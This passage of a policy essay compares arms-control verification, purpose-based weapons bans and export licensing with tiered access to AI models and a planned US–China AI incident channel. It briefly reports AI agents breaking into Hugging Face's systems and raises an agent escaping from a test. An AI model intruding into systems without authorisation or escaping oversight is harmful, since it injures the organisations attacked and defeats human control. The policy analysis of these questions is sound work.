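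Counting by type creates a problem when an air force uses the same airframe for other jobs, such as refuelling. An agreed statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, exempted aircraft with "functionally related observable differences" that showed they could not serve as heavy bombers. The lack of a bomb bay could qualify, but different paint would not. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 of its tankers such differences. The United States added a rounded fairing to the wing roots of B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

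Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both honoured it until 1986. In November of that year, Time magazine reported, the United States exceeded the treaty's ceiling by equipping its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles. The Reagan administration did so openly because it no longer wanted to be bound by the limit, so the breach did not result from a failure of verification.

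The Backfire, a Soviet bomber, was harder to classify. It was built mainly for targets in Europe and at sea, but some American analysts thought it could reach the United States, especially if it refuelled in the air. Stephen Croker, writing while opponents were still attacking the treaty, describes it as one of several "gray area" weapons that fitted badly into the talks because they had more than one mission. The United States conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber. In return, the Soviet Union gave a written assurance that it would not give the aircraft intercontinental range or build more than 30 a year. No visible feature could have settled the argument, since a crew can refit a refuelling probe and any aircraft with a probe can refuel from a tanker.

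Later treaties relied more on arbitrary counting rules. New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. A fleet of 60 bombers able to carry 16 weapons each would count as 60 warheads, not 960. The undercount was deliberate. Bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons, so inspectors had little to count, and both sides considered slow aircraft less useful than missiles for a surprise attack.

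New START also let a country remove a bomber from the count by converting it to conventional use and showing the result to inspectors. Such a conversion reassures the other side only for as long as it would take to reverse. From 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had made some B-52s and submarine launch tubes permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons. The United States maintained that the conversions met the treaty's terms.

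### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a culture of anthrax that would be illegal in a weapons factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Inspectors can measure quantity, and while a few grams of nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, several tonnes cannot be.

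A rule about purpose covers inventions nobody has thought of yet. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not then on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled substances. The attack still broke the convention because its ban depends on purpose. The member states added Novichok agents to the lists the following year, which made them easier to monitor, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

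Inspectors cannot observe what a state intends to do with a chemical. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later attributed several chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical used to purify drinking water, so inspectors would have had no grounds to confiscate it before the attacks proved its illegal purpose.

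The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union hid much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit it until 1992. The chemical convention has done better, partly because it adds declarations, lists and inspections to the same kind of prohibition. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

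### Licensing a user

An export licence allows a company to sell something to one customer that it may not sell to another. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who points out that ordinary licensing continues and that sales to American military users or for military purposes are still forbidden. To enforce the military restriction, Chinese officials have to know who is buying the gallium and where it goes afterwards. This is easy if the buyer is an arms company but much harder if it makes chips for both phones and radars, because the gallium in the two products is indistinguishable.

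American controls on AI chips face a different difficulty because a customer can use a chip without possessing it. Chinese companies that could not import the most advanced American chips could rent time on them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to prevent this. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Officials therefore have to consider a data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself, and it is too early to judge the new rule.

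### One AI model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same AI model with different safeguards. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests that OpenAI allows selected users to make. In both cases, rules about who has access and what the safeguards block separate ordinary from severe use, while the trained model stays the same.

Banning a model would take it away from everyone, including people who would use it to repair software. Developers instead set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-1, that lead to stronger safeguards. Satellites can photograph a converted bomber, but they can't detect a change to a model's safeguards, and the model's owner can reverse that change at once. Outsiders therefore depend on the company's word or on auditors whom the company lets in.

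The remaining factors are purpose and user. The public version of a model has to infer purpose from the request, but a hospital's server administrator and an attacker could use the same words to ask whether a flaw in the server is exploitable. This is why commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack on their company.

Tiered access bases the decision on the person rather than the request. A company can check a customer's name, employer and job, and then loosen the safeguards for that customer. These facts are only a proxy for intention, because a real security engineer can still misuse the model. But the company has a large advantage over an exporter because the model stays on its own computers. It can record what a customer does and cut off access the same day, whereas China cannot recall a shipment of gallium. Customers lose some secrecy under this arrangement.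 A security firm that submits its clients' code also reveals which of their flaws are still unrepaired, so it may prefer a weaker model that it can run privately.

Strict checks keep out more defenders than attackers because there are far more defenders. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 applicants for less restricted access, for example, only 100 might be malicious.

| | Malicious users approved | Defenders turned away |
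|---|---|---|
| Check that passes 95% of defenders and 5% of malicious users | 5 | 4,995 |
| Check that passes 80% of defenders and 1% of malicious users | 1 | 19,980 |

The stricter check stops four more malicious users and turns away almost 15,000 more defenders, or about 3,700 for each additional malicious user stopped. That may be justified if one malicious user could shut down a power grid, but perhaps not if the worst likely result is a stolen customer list. The right strictness depends on the capability, which is an argument for having several tiers.

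Defenders who work alone or in small organizations will probably be turned away more often than those in large ones. A bank with a security department can prove who its staff are, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for the work, and a small clinic may have nobody to fill in the application. Selected users can partly make up for this by finding and fixing flaws in common software, since the clinic then receives the patch without using the model. But they can do little about mistakes in the clinic's own settings, or about an old program that only the clinic still runs.

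### The limit set by open-weight models

A developer can refuse requests only for a model it controls, and it cannot withdraw an open-weight model from a particular user after publishing it. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, the lag that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026, tiered access keeps a given ability from the general public for about half a year at most.

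When models are improving quickly, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks only about 55 to 36 per cent as long. Restricted models would therefore always be able to do some things that freely available ones could not, but each ability would stay restricted only briefly. A single open release could also change the size of the gap.

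Even a four-month head start helps if defenders use it well. In the earlier repair-window example, half the computers still at risk installed the patch every ten days. After 120 days, fewer than one in 4,000 would still be unpatched. Real users patch less regularly, but a flaw that selected defenders find in the first week would be far less dangerous by the time an open-weight model could find it. A company that took six weeks to approve its first defenders would lose about a third of the head start.

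The institute's estimate applies to cyber tasks and is of little use for biology, where screening synthetic DNA orders would remain useful even after an open-weight model caught up.

An American company's tiers also have no effect on models from other countries. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are already using. A lead helps if defenders receive the better models first. But it does not remove older abilities from anyone who already has them, and a government cannot be sure how long the lead will last.

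### Giving notice

Some agreements are meant to prevent misunderstandings about capabilities without limiting the capabilities themselves. Since 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the launch site and expected landing area. The agreement requires little of either side and reveals almost nothing that the other's radars wouldn't show anyway. Neither side could break it secretly, because the launch itself is visible.

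Advance notice of a rocket launch can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar operators. Norway had told Russia about the research rocket that alarmed Russian radar operators in 1995, but the Russian bureaucracy failed to pass the message on to them. A treaty that required more notice from Norway would not have prevented that mistake.

In June 2024, researchers proposed that the United States adapt a practice from software security to warn of dangerous AI capabilities. In that practice, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing. Under the proposal, an AI developer or outside tester who found a dangerous ability in a model would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies able to respond, grouped by subject, so that they could start responding before the ability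 became public.

The proposal describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer discovers before release that its model is very good at breaking into computers, and works with the government to find weaknesses in essential services with the same model. In the other, an improvement to a freely available biological design tool makes it noticeably better at designing pathogens. It is too late to restrict the tool, so the agencies follow its progress and gradually prepare countermeasures.

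The analogy with software is weakest in the second case, because no single repair can remove an ability that a model has already given to many people, the way a patch removes a software flaw. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal also thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, cautious companies might report everything and bury the serious cases, while others might decide that nothing they had found was covered. The coordinator would also be a target for foreign spies, because it would hold a list of the most dangerous things AI models can do and the defences not yet in place.

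The proposal started from reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies could still report voluntarily, but Congress would probably have to create any new general duty to report.

### The US–China incident channel

Neither domestic reports nor launch notices would help much if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital or an electricity network in another. The nearest precedent is a 1971 American-Soviet agreement that requires each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear explosion. Both governments knew what a nuclear explosion was, but it is much less clear what would count as an AI incident.

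The United States and China took several years to agree even to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in both countries. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to establish the channel and a regular dialogue on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

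Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two countries would likely use the channel if an agent from one accessed computers in the other without authorisation. In the same discussion, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to use it only for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents would have met Triolo's standard if the company had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's.

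A low threshold would produce many reports and help both sides learn what ordinary accidents look like, but it would also require companies to admit embarrassing failures to a rival government. With a high threshold, officials on both sides might have no practice before the first real emergency.

Triolo also points out that neither government can report what it has not been told, so each would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Even that may not be enough. A perfect connection between Washington and Beijing would have carried no message in the three days after Hugging Face announced its intrusion, when OpenAI had still noticed nothing. The delay that matters is:

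time until the other government knows = time to notice + time to report at home + time to pass it on

The channel shortens only the last part.

The government that receives a message has to decide whether to believe it, because a state that had attacked a power grid on purpose could falsely say that an AI agent had escaped from a test. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Releasing the agent's records could help, but might reveal how the model works or what its developer had been testing. A quick message followed by evidence would still be better than silence, because the victim could at least delay its response while it checked.

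Chinese commentary suggests that Beijing wants detailed rules. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) lists what China and the United States planned to discuss in November 2026: what makes a risk serious, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian belongs to China's state broadcaster and cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, so the list is a fair guide to what China was asking for, but not to what the United States would accept.

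Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. The two governments have agreed to build a channel, but they will not have agreed on when to use it until they settle the questions on the Chinese list.

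The leaders also reached an understanding in Shenzhen about military AI, according to Bessent, who said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions the understanding. Without a text, a major operation and human involvement are both undefined, and neither side could show that the other had broken its word.

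The meeting came three days after the new American limits on AI chips, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures in response to them. Export controls dominated the talks in 2024 and could do so again. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful even when relations are tense, but will last only if both sides trust it with sensitive information.
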